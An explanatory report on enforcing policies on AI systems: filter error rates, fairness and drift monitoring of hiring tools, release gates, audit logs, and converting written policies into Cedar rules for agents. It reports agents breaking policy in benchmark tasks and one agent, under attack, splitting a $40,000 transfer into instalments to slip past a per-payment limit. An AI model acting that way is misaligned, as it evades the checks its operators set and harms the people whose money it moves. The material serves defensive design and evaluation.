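
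Escalation avoids most of the wrongful blocks but takes a lot of staff time. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, 1,470 alarms a day take 49 hours, the work of about six full-time employees. Two-thirds of what they read will be harmless, and they won't see the 25 missed breaches.

Catching more breaches would barely improve the share of correct alarms. Even if the filter caught all 500, only 33% of its alarms would be correct, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of permitted messages. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of permitted messages. Organisations can get closer to that rate by setting a higher threshold for flagging messages. If the filter then caught 80% of breaches and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other messages, 80% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 100 breaches a day. One option is to block messages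 automatically above a high threshold and escalate those that only exceed a lower one.

The assumed error rates are realistic. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial filter for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English messages, it caught 88.6% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of messages were harmful, about a quarter of those it flagged would be harmful. The share might be higher in practice, because most harmless test messages closely resembled harmful ones, and the filter flagged none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects. When Tuzhykov ran the same test three times, the filter's verdicts varied on 3.2% of cases.

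### The legal objection

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue against relying on guardrails, which they describe as cheap, general filters that catch obvious problems but do not assess legal standards. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial advice, or a system can discriminate, without using any banned words. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in this argument, but their objection deserves an answer on its merits.

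Organisations can now write their own policies for a filter to apply, and *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests filters used this way. The university researchers behind it built one of the models tested but are independent of the vendors of the others. They used two sets of cases with user-defined policies: AdaptiveSafety, which they created and which has 1,000 records of requests and agent behaviour, and DynaBench, which has 543 conversations. About half the cases in each set break the policy. The false-alarm rates below follow from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

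| Model | AdaptiveSafety: breaches missed | AdaptiveSafety: false alarms | DynaBench: breaches missed | DynaBench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, fixed categories | 74% | 8% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 42% | 25% | 9% |
| Jev | 12% | 23% | 28% | 5% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 21% |

Qwen3Guard missed most breaches because it applied its own safety categories even when given the policy, which supports the objection to general-purpose filters. The other models caught far more, so customisation helps, but none did well on both test sets. AdaGuard's false-alarm rate was low on the kind of cases it was trained on and seven times higher on DynaBench. Even at the lower rate, only about 11% of AdaGuard's alarms would be correct if 0.5% of messages broke policy. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may do better.

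### How the wording of a policy affects errors

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that Uber uses to keep its agents to their intended jobs. They tested it on messages for four assistants, including one for banking and one for travel. With only a general description of the assistant, the filter approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted requests, it approved 9.9% of them, and with their revised list, 4.7%. The filter wrongly blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages in all three cases.

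The filter did much worse with a list of forbidden requests than with a list of permitted ones, approving 49.0% of what it should have blocked. A forbidden list can describe known attacks, but it can't cover every request that falls outside a travel assistant's job. The results may overstate how well the permitted list works, because Pal and colleagues used the same list to decide which test messages were legitimate.

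Adding examples to the rules also helps. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested rules for a commercial product that checks the actions of coding agents. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev caught 89.3% of breaches but flagged 30.6% of harmless actions. False alarms were common partly because Jev checked every action against 23 rules, and a mistake on any one was enough to interrupt the agent. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, Jev caught 98.2% of breaches and flagged 4.8% of harmless actions. On scenarios that Beno wrote later, the examples reduced false alarms from 25.0% to 6.7%. All the actions were synthetic, so an organisation would still need to test its rules on its own cases.

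Someone also has to label those test cases correctly, which is hard. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) re-examined 12,000 cases from a public test of policy compliance. Only 4,640 had both enough material to determine whether the policy had been broken and an official label that the researchers agreed with.

### What customisation can't fix

Models make more mistakes when rules have exceptions, as legal duties often do. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule in a policy that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when the policy also had exceptions and conditional requirements. The EU AI Act has this structure too, since its exemption for narrow procedural tasks doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

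A filter can block a message correctly without finding every broken rule, so these scores understate how useful the models are for blocking. GPT-5.5 was also more accurate when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy that affected that rule. It then found the exact list in 51.5% of the cases with exceptions, but checking each rule separately costs more.

Some legal duties, such as Colorado's duty to explain an automated system's role in a refusal, depend on facts that aren't in the text. A filter can check that a rejection letter contains such an explanation, but it would need the company's records to check whether the explanation is true. It also can't detect discrimination from a single letter.

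## Rules over many decisions: fairness, drift and release approval

A rejection letter can be accurate and complete even if the tool behind it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Every hiring process rejects people, so a single rejection can't reveal this difference, and someone has to compare the groups to find it. Reading one applicant's file may not help either, because AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain, as Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

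To enforce a policy on such patterns, an organisation needs a program that works through stored decisions on a schedule:

1. Staff keep an inventory of AI systems, with the owner, purpose and current version of each.
2. Each system stores a record of every decision.
3. The program computes a measure, such as each group's selection rate, once a month.
4. It compares the measure with a threshold that the organisation chose in advance.
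5. If the measure crosses the threshold, the program alerts the owner, restricts the system or suspends it.

A restricted hiring tool might still advance applicants to interview but send every proposed rejection to a recruiter.

The program also needs a record of which group each applicant belongs to. The employer should store this record where neither the tool nor the recruiters can access it.

### The four-fifths rule in numbers

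The best-known threshold for hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
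| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Selected | 60 | 33 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% |

The ratio is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the program would flag the tool. If the employer had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the program would not have flagged the tool.

A standard significance test asks how often a gap this large would occur if both groups had the same chance of selection. Overall, the employer selected 93 of 350 applicants, or 26.6%. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then

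√(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/200 + 1/150)) = 0.048

The observed difference of 0.08 is 1.68 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. A fair process would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but it doesn't show that the tool is fair. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.51 to 1.06, so the data are consistent with both a severe disadvantage for group B and no disadvantage.

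### What an automatic suspension would get wrong

A program that suspended the tool whenever the ratio fell below 0.8 would often react to chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. In the example, if both groups had a true selection rate of 30%, samples of 200 and 150 would still put one group below four-fifths of the other roughly one time in six. A fair tool checked every month on new samples of that size would have about a 90% chance of being suspended at least once within a year.

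The ratio can also mislead if the program combines different jobs. The totals below are the same as before:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 27 of 135 | 20% |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 33 of 150 | 30% and 22% |

Within each job, the two groups do equally well. The totals differ because most of group B applied for office jobs, which are harder to get. The Guidelines avoid this problem by assessing the selection process for each job. Under the Guidelines, even a large gap may not amount to adverse impact if a special recruitment drive has made one group's applicants unusual.

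Even a real gap in selection rates doesn't show that the tool is at fault. Requiring a lorry licence may exclude more women than men, but lorry drivers need one. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. That takes evidence about the job, which selection rates don't provide.

If the employer suspends the tool, applicants may have to wait, or recruiters may take over the screening and produce the same gap or a larger one. The employer should therefore decide in advance what will replace the tool, and measure the replacement too.

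The most dangerous automatic response would be to add points to group B's scores until the ratio reached 0.8. Since 1991, US law has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The program can report a gap, but people have to find its cause and change the process for everyone.

### Minimum samples and intervals

A minimum sample size prevents the worst false alarms. If an employer selects three of ten applicants from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would make the rates equal. The program should report "not enough data" in such cases, not "pass". Under the Guidelines, an employer with too few applicants can use evidence from a longer period. If the next 350 applicants in the earlier example produced the same figures, the combined p-value would be about 0.02.

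A program can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could alert the owner when the ratio falls below 0.8, start an investigation when the confidence interval excludes equal rates, and suspend the tool only when the whole interval lies below 0.8. With the rates in the example, meeting the last condition would require about 6,300 applicants. Most employers would never have that many for a single job, so a person must be able to suspend the tool on weaker evidence. Otherwise, a rule designed to avoid false alarms would leave applicants exposed to a biased tool for years.

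Very large samples raise the opposite problem. Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants in each group and selects 30% of one and 25.5% of the other. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, a difference this size can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A program that checks only the ratio would not flag it.

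Significance tests also produce more false alarms when a program repeats them. If the program tests a fair tool on new applicants each month at the 5% significance level, the tool has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. A 1% level reduces this to 11% but also makes real gaps harder to detect.

### The rule's standing in the United States

The four-fifths rule remains in the federal regulations, but federal agencies are abandoning it. In May 2023, EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained how employers might assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. The commission has since decided to stop investigations based on this theory, according to *The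 Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution. Its main objection is to the requirement that employers who find adverse impact validate the selection procedure, which means producing evidence that it relates to job performance. Validation involves 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office argues that ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and that such a heavy burden pushes employers towards hiring by race to avoid a disparity.

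OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and the firm expects it to have a limited practical effect on private employers. By late October, the EEOC had sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission scheduled final action for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. No final rule appears to have come out by early December.

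Rescission wouldn't end disparate-impact liability, because the statute imposes it. The EEOC (2026) states that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. A lawyer quoted in June in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said that private plaintiffs can still bring such claims and that courts still cite the Guidelines. Some state laws may also require employers to collect data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

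An employer therefore still has good reason to measure selection rates. It can use the four-fifths rule as an internal warning threshold, but a ratio above 0.8 never proved legality and offers even less legal protection now.

### Drift alerts

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. A tool that passed its tests in January may perform worse by June. The direct way to detect drift is to compare predictions with results, but results can come late. A lender, for example, may wait a year or more to learn whether borrowers repay. Drift alerts therefore often track the system's inputs or scores instead.

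One common measure is the population stability index. It divides scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose a hiring tool used to give 50% of applicants a low score, 30% a medium score and 20% a high score. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.1 × 0.223 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a large change. But sample size matters here too, because with three bands and 50 applicants a month, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.04.

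A drift alert doesn't identify the cause. Higher scores could mean that the employer has advertised on a better website, that applicants have learned which words raise their scores, or that the vendor has changed the model. The employer can test the last possibility by running the same stored applications through the tool every week, because any change in their scores must come from the tool.

The right response depends on the harm a delay would cause. If an airline's refund agent pays out three times its usual weekly total, the cause may be a storm or fraud. Suspending the agent would strand customers after a storm, while an alert alone could let fraud continue all weekend. The airline could temporarily lower the automatic limit from €200 to €50 and escalate larger refunds until someone has investigated the increase.

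### Release gates

Monitoring finds problems after a system has started making decisions. A release gate is an earlier enforcement point that stops a new or changed system from going live until the required tests and approvals are on record. For a hiring tool, the gate might require a named owner, an inventory entry, test results for each group, a working decision log and approval from the legal department.

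The gate should tie this evidence to one exact version. If a team rewrites a tool's prompt after testing it, the test results describe a different system. A program can detect such a change by comparing a fingerprint of the model version, prompt, tools and rules with that of the tested version, and refuse the release if they differ. This check doesn't measure the quality of the tests. A bias test on 20 invented CVs would satisfy a rule that only requires a bias test, so the rule should also specify the data and the minimum sample size.

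Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, has several controls of this kind. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a compliance area that connects to Azure Policy, the company's service for setting rules on cloud resources. Administrators can write rules on five subjects:

| Subject | What a rule can require |
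|---|---|
| Models | Only approved models or publishers, and no preview versions |
| Agents | Approved agent types and trusted software images |
| Tools | Approved tool types, connectors and tool servers |
| Network access | Only permitted outside destinations |
| Safety controls | Filters for harmful content, jailbreaks or indirect attacks, and custom controls |

Suppose a bank approves two models and a team tries to deploy a third. Depending on how the administrator has set the rule, Azure Policy can refuse the deployment, which works as a release gate, or just report it. If the third model was already running when the bank introduced the rule, Azure Policy lists it as a violation but leaves it running, so someone has to remove it.

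In Foundry, an administrator can start from a rule and see which systems violate it, while a developer can start from an agent and see which rules it fails and why. Two other views show security recommendations and data protection findings. Microsoft also offers tests, including simulated attacks, that measure whether a control works.

These rules mostly concern how a system is set up. An agent can use an approved model, approved tools and every required filter and still reject one group of applicants more often than another. The bank would have to measure this difference from its own decision records.

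### What the log must contain

An auditor who questions a decision months later needs to be able to reach the same verdict from the record. Take the customer Ben, whose €150 refund an airline refused because he had already flown. If the log holds only his ticket number and the word "Deny", the auditor must look up the ticket again, and the booking record may have changed since. A usable log entry contains:

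| Entry | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| The proposed action with all its arguments | What the agent asked for |
| The facts the engine received, with their source and time | Whether the flight counted as flown at that moment |
| The versions of the rules, engine and agent | Which rules applied |
| The verdict and the rules that determined it | Why the engine refused |
| Any exception, and who approved it | Whether someone had authority to override |
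| What happened afterwards | Whether money moved despite the refusal |

With these, the auditor can run the old rules on the old facts. If the result differs from the logged verdict, either the log or the engine is wrong. For a classifier, the log must also include the text, score, threshold and model version. Even then, a rerun may not reproduce the verdict, because some filters give different answers to the same text.

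The agent must not be able to edit or delete log entries. The log should also record when no check ran, because a check that fails open leaves no verdict.

Measuring fairness requires records of everyone who applied, including those the tool rejected. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep these records, or a suitable sample if there are many applicants. If an employer keeps no data and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labour market, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. Federal agencies are unlikely to do so at present, but an employer without records will still struggle to defend itself against a private claim.

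### Changing a rule or granting an exception

Anyone who can change a rule can permit what it forbids, so rule changes need their own controls. One person should propose the change and another should approve it. Before the change takes effect, a program should run the new version on stored cases and list every verdict that would differ. If an airline raises its refund limit from €200 to €300, the list should contain only refunds between those amounts. If a refund for a flown ticket also appears, the change contains a mistake.

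Thresholds for fairness and drift need particular protection because people are tempted to change them just after a bad result. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.73 could lengthen the period, merge two jobs or raise the minimum sample until the alarm disappears. Any of these changes might be reasonable in itself. The employer should set the period, job groupings and minimum sample before looking at the data, and keep the original result if it later changes the method.

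An exception permits something for a limited time without changing the rule. After a storm, the airline might allow refunds of up to €600 for passengers on 12 cancelled flights, for three days. The policy engine can enforce those limits if the exception is a record with a scope, a reason, an approver and an expiry date. An informal instruction to "switch the check off for now" has none of these, and staff may forget to switch it back on. Frequent exceptions to the same rule suggest that the rule no longer fits the policy.

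### Systems missing from the inventory

None of these controls covers a system that the organisation doesn't know it has. The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and sells no governance software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the AI inventory of the IRS, the US tax authority. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025.

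The IRS required its staff to report all AI uses internally, but the auditors found several missing from its inventory. The inventory left out AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gather online information to help the criminal investigation unit build cases. It also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't known the service involved AI. The IRS added other systems late. For example, work on a tool to identify possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the IRS didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025.

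GAO also found at least one fault in each of 62 listed entries, such as a missing status or business unit. One entry covered a tool that selects tax returns for audit in three different settings. IRS officials defended the single entry, saying the uses share a similar goal. But a fairness measure computed for that entry could combine different groups of taxpayers and mislead in the same way as the combined warehouse and office figures.

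Some of the causes were organisational. Staff responsible for contracted AI knew about the governance process but didn't realise it applied to them. The IRS also suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 after losing staff, and in March it suspended central reviews of AI uses in response to changing federal guidance. It issued a clearer policy in February 2026.

Other agencies have had similar trouble. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. These audits don't give the share of AI systems that inventories miss, because the auditors could count only the systems they found. Companies may well do worse, but the audits covered only public agencies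 with a legal duty to keep an inventory.

An organisation can make registration a condition of access. If the applicant database issues credentials only to systems in the inventory, an unregistered hiring tool can't read it. This won't stop a recruiter from pasting CVs into a personal chatbot account, or a supplier from adding AI ranking to software the employer already uses. The employer can block unapproved chatbots on its own devices, but not on the recruiter's phone. It can require suppliers to disclose AI in new contracts, and it can search existing contracts for mentions of AI. An IRS official who tested keyword searches on contract documents thought the approach was feasible, although colleagues warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology.

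## Turning a written policy into rules

Most policies begin as sentences such as "large refunds need approval". An employee can ask a colleague what counts as large, but a policy engine can apply only the rules it has, so someone must specify the amount in advance, along with several other details the sentence omits.

### What "large refunds need approval" leaves open

If an airline defines a "large" refund as one over €200, it also needs a rule for other currencies, because a $220 refund is worth €198 at 1.11 dollars to the euro and €204 at 1.08. Using the rate on the day the customer paid would at least prevent whether the refund counts as large from changing while the customer waits.

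An airline's agent that may refund up to €200 without approval can also pay out €450 in three instalments of €150. The airline can prevent this by applying the limit to the total refunded on each booking, though a customer with three bookings could still get €200 on each. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules, and reports a test in which the banking rules limited who could receive money but not how much. An agent under attack sent $40,000 to a known payee in four instalments of $10,000, although the user had only asked a question.

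The airline must also decide who may approve a refund and what one approval covers. The airline policy in τ²-Bench requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent broke this and other requirements. In the same recordings, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the policy if every change needed its own "yes", compared with 36.8% if one "yes" could cover several changes announced together.

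Finally, the payment system may be unable to report earlier refunds. The program could then allow the refund, refuse it or escalate it, and the way the rule is written may decide which, even if nobody intended it. As with the missing `flown` field in the earlier Cedar example, a missing refund total can disable a prohibition and let the refund through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a similar problem with a rule that checks each recipient of a message. The rule allowed messages that listed no recipient, so its developers added a second rule to block them.

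In Cedar, one set of answers looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Booking
) when {
  context has totalCents &&
  (
    context.totalCents <= 20000 ||
    (
      context has approval &&
      context.approval.role == "supervisor" &&
      context.approval.booking == resource &&
      context.approval.totalCents == context.totalCents
    )
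  )
};
```

`totalCents` is the new refund plus all earlier refunds on the booking, in euro cents. The airline's software has to calculate this total and take the approval from staff records, not from the agent. An approval works only once, because the total rises after each refund and no longer matches the approved figure. Because this is a permit rule, a missing total leads to a refusal.

Different people would probably turn the same policy into different rules. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports an experiment in which US researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that issued speeding tickets. Even for such a simple law, the number and type of tickets varied significantly. A sensor takes readings continuously, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a minute above the limit is one offence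 or many.

The programmers had no legal training, but training may not solve the problem. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) studied how legally trained people turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The blogger gauntlet173 reports in *ICAIL 2021* that the three participants in an experiment of this kind still encoded the rules in significantly different ways. But, as the blogger points out, different code can express the same interpretation.

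The airline's refund manager should therefore make these decisions, not the engineer who writes the rule. The manager should also add them to the written policy, so that staff and software follow the same version.

### How many policies state a requirement at all

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how much of a written policy can be turned into rules. They began by looking through 80 security and safety benchmarks for AI agents to find requirements that someone could verify from an agent's actions.

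| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No security or safety requirements | 49 (61%) |
| Only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 2 (3%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) |

Most benchmarks therefore require agents to follow common sense, but their developers disagree about what that is. One benchmark requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing the information suits the social setting.

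Examples of good behaviour don't always reveal the missing rule either. One benchmark of business tasks includes two that no sensible rule could satisfy together. The agent is supposed to refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", because that would breach privacy, but to answer almost the same question when it is worded "after assessing recent discussions".

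These figures come from researchers' tests, and companies may write clearer policies. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent test agents with a narrow job, such as airline service. This makes sense because a developer can list the forbidden actions more easily for an agent with 16 booking tools than for a general assistant.

### How much of a policy can become rules

Hong and colleagues then broke three policies down into individual requirements. The airline policy from τ²-Bench and the policy from CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant, came with their benchmarks. For the third, they chose MedAgentBench because they wanted a field where mistakes are dangerous. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can work with medical records. It has 300 tasks from two physicians, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a test, and a simulated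 records system with 100 patient profiles.

MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had AI models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the agent's job and tools. An automated hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm, produced 5,138 more candidates. The researchers sampled and merged these candidates until 38 remained, for a total of 88 requirements.

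They set aside sentences that only gave information, that no agent behaviour could satisfy, or that made no sense for the available tools. For the rest, they asked whether program code could enforce the requirement without a model's judgement:

| Policy | Author | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Benchmark developers | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | Benchmark developers | 18 | 17 (94%) |
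| Medical records | AI models | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The total depends heavily on the medical policy. Without it, the share would be 59 of 69, or 86%. No clinician reviewed that policy, so its 60% is weak evidence about what a hospital would find. Calling a requirement "enforceable" also assumes that somebody knows the right values to put in the rule. The researchers didn't implement ten of the 34 medical requirements because these needed expert knowledge, such as the correct dosage units for each drug.

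They considered six kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Airline example |
|---|---|
| API validation, which tests a tool call against known facts | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint, which limits the form of the model's output | Reject anything that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Have software, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
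| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |
| Temporal logic, which controls the order of steps | Block all other tools until the login tool has succeeded |
| Information flow, which controls where data may go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |

The first four kinds are simple and need few resources, and they were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. API validation alone covered about two-thirds. The other five requirements, all medical, needed one of the last two kinds.

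An organisation with coding agents may need those two more often, since rules about earlier steps are common in software projects.

### What resists encoding

The remaining 33 requirements are of four main kinds. Some concern style, such as a medical assistant's duty to stay neutral, and others forbid made-up information. A third kind sets the order of a conversation, such as requiring an airline agent to ask for the customer's details before the trip details. The last kind needs common sense, such as the rule that the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", because somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

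Hong and colleagues suggest that rewording can make some of these requirements enforceable. A stronger version of the conversation rule would split the work between two agents, with the second able to ask about the trip only after the first has obtained the customer's details. This would guarantee the order but require rebuilding the system.

A weaker version of the compensation rule would block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this easily, but the rewording changes the policy. A customer who writes "I want money for the delay" has asked explicitly and would get nothing. The agent could also tell customers to type the word, which is the kind of offer the policy forbids. An organisation should accept such a rewording only if the policy's owner would have been willing to write the policy that way.

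The requirements that no rewording can rescue need a classifier or a person.

### Violations and task success

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on all three benchmarks with and without the checks. The agents always had the full policy in their prompt. In the runs without enforcement, the researchers counted violations by logging the actions that the same checks would have blocked.

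| Agent and tasks | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 airline tasks | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, 50 airline tasks | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, 100 in-car tasks | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, 300 medical tasks | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| GPT-5, 50 hostile medical tasks | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The checks rule out these violations by design, as they do on the airline tasks. The gains in task success are statistically significant on the in-car and medical tasks, but both airline gains could be due to chance.

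The medical gain also depends on which unchecked agent is used for comparison. The one in the table had eight purpose-built tools. When the agent instead wrote its own requests to the records system, as in the original benchmark, it succeeded in 64% of tasks, which isn't significantly different from 67%. It also broke the policy more often, in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of hostile ones. Better-designed tools may therefore prevent many violations without any rules.

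Given these results, simple checks are unlikely to badly damage an agent's work, at least when researchers write them carefully and test them on the benchmark's own data. Rules that a model writes from a policy document may be worse.

### Having a model write the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. The pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) extracts rules from policy documents, along with each rule's scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence. Its output closely matched that of people doing the same work.

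Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline from the company Sondera that produces Cedar rules:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the actions and data fields that rules may mention.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts rules from the agent's instructions, its tools and the written policy.
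3. A second program checks the draft for syntax errors, references to fields that don't exist, rules that conflict and empty rules that can never have an effect. It returns any errors to the model, which can try again up to three times.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the meaning of the rules with the policy and sends back criticism.

The resulting rules stay fixed, whereas Sapien writes a new policy for each task. The third step is deterministic, but it can't check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning. The fourth step does that with a model, which can misread a sentence just as the first model did.

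Mondl and colleagues tried the pipeline on the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had generated. They also had a model copy further restrictions from Hong and colleagues' hand-coded checks. They then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar engine and counted a run as blocked if the rules denied any of its calls.

### What 89 out of 89 means

On ordinary tasks where the agent wrote its own requests, it tried to change a record in 89 runs, and the rules blocked all 89. Mondl and colleagues present results like this as evidence that their rules cover much more of the policy than the 23 requirements Hong and colleagues implemented. They probably do, but a rule can cover a requirement without enforcing it correctly.

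The results for all the recorded runs with an attempted change make the problem clearer:

| Recorded runs | Ordinary tasks blocked | Hostile tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Purpose-built tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |
| Total | 253 of 259 (98%) | 99 of 99 (100%) |

The rules stopped physicians' routine requests almost as often as they did attempts to manipulate the agent. A single rule blocking all changes to records would have stopped 100% of both and also passed the check for contradictions.

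Some of the blocks may have been right. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get the user's confirmation before any change. Both check the same yes-or-no field, so they amount to one test. An agent that skipped the confirmation did break the policy, and a live agent might have responded to the refusal by asking the user and trying again. The agent in a recorded run can't do that, so the replay can't show whether the rules would add one question for a clinician or make the agent useless. In the original design by Jiang and colleagues, the agent could only read, write or finish at each step, so a user couldn't confirm anything. Hong and colleagues added a simulated user who could.

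Other rules look wrong or doubtful when compared with the policy:

- One rule blocks any order for a test or referral with a stated priority other than "stat", meaning immediate. It fired 280 times. It came from Hong and colleagues' code, while the written policy says nearly the opposite, that an order should be urgent only if the user asked for that. To order a routine referral, the agent would have to leave the priority out.
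- The policy tells the agent to stop and report after a tool error. The rule blocks every tool call while the last tool result is an error, and it fired 346 times. If only a successful call can clear the error, the agent can never act again.
- "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. The number is a guess, based on the fact that legitimate requests in the recordings rarely exceeded ten.
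- The policy asks the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended. The rule forbids duplicates outright, so a nurse who measures the same blood pressure twice in one session can't record the second reading.

Some rules are also too loose. One requires the user to confirm, before a prescription, that the patient's allergies have been reviewed. The software looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's earlier messages, so it might count "I haven't checked her allergies" as confirmation.

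Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether agents could still complete their tasks, but they warn that overly narrow rules can make an agent so unhelpful that developers turn the protection off. Checking whether the blocks were correct would require showing a sample of them to a clinician and running the agent live with the rules in force. Reddy and colleagues did the equivalent for their airline checks and found that only 5% of one check's blocks were correct.

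### Rules that can't work

A program can catch some errors in translating a policy into rules without interpreting the policy. Yu and colleagues had a small model turn the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench into candidate rules, then checked each one against the list of available tools. They found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%). These defects would stop a rule from working properly regardless of what the policy meant.

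The worst candidate rule came from the retail policy's instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Exempting those two tools fixed the rule. Another candidate required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight, and others depended on details that the relevant tool doesn't receive.

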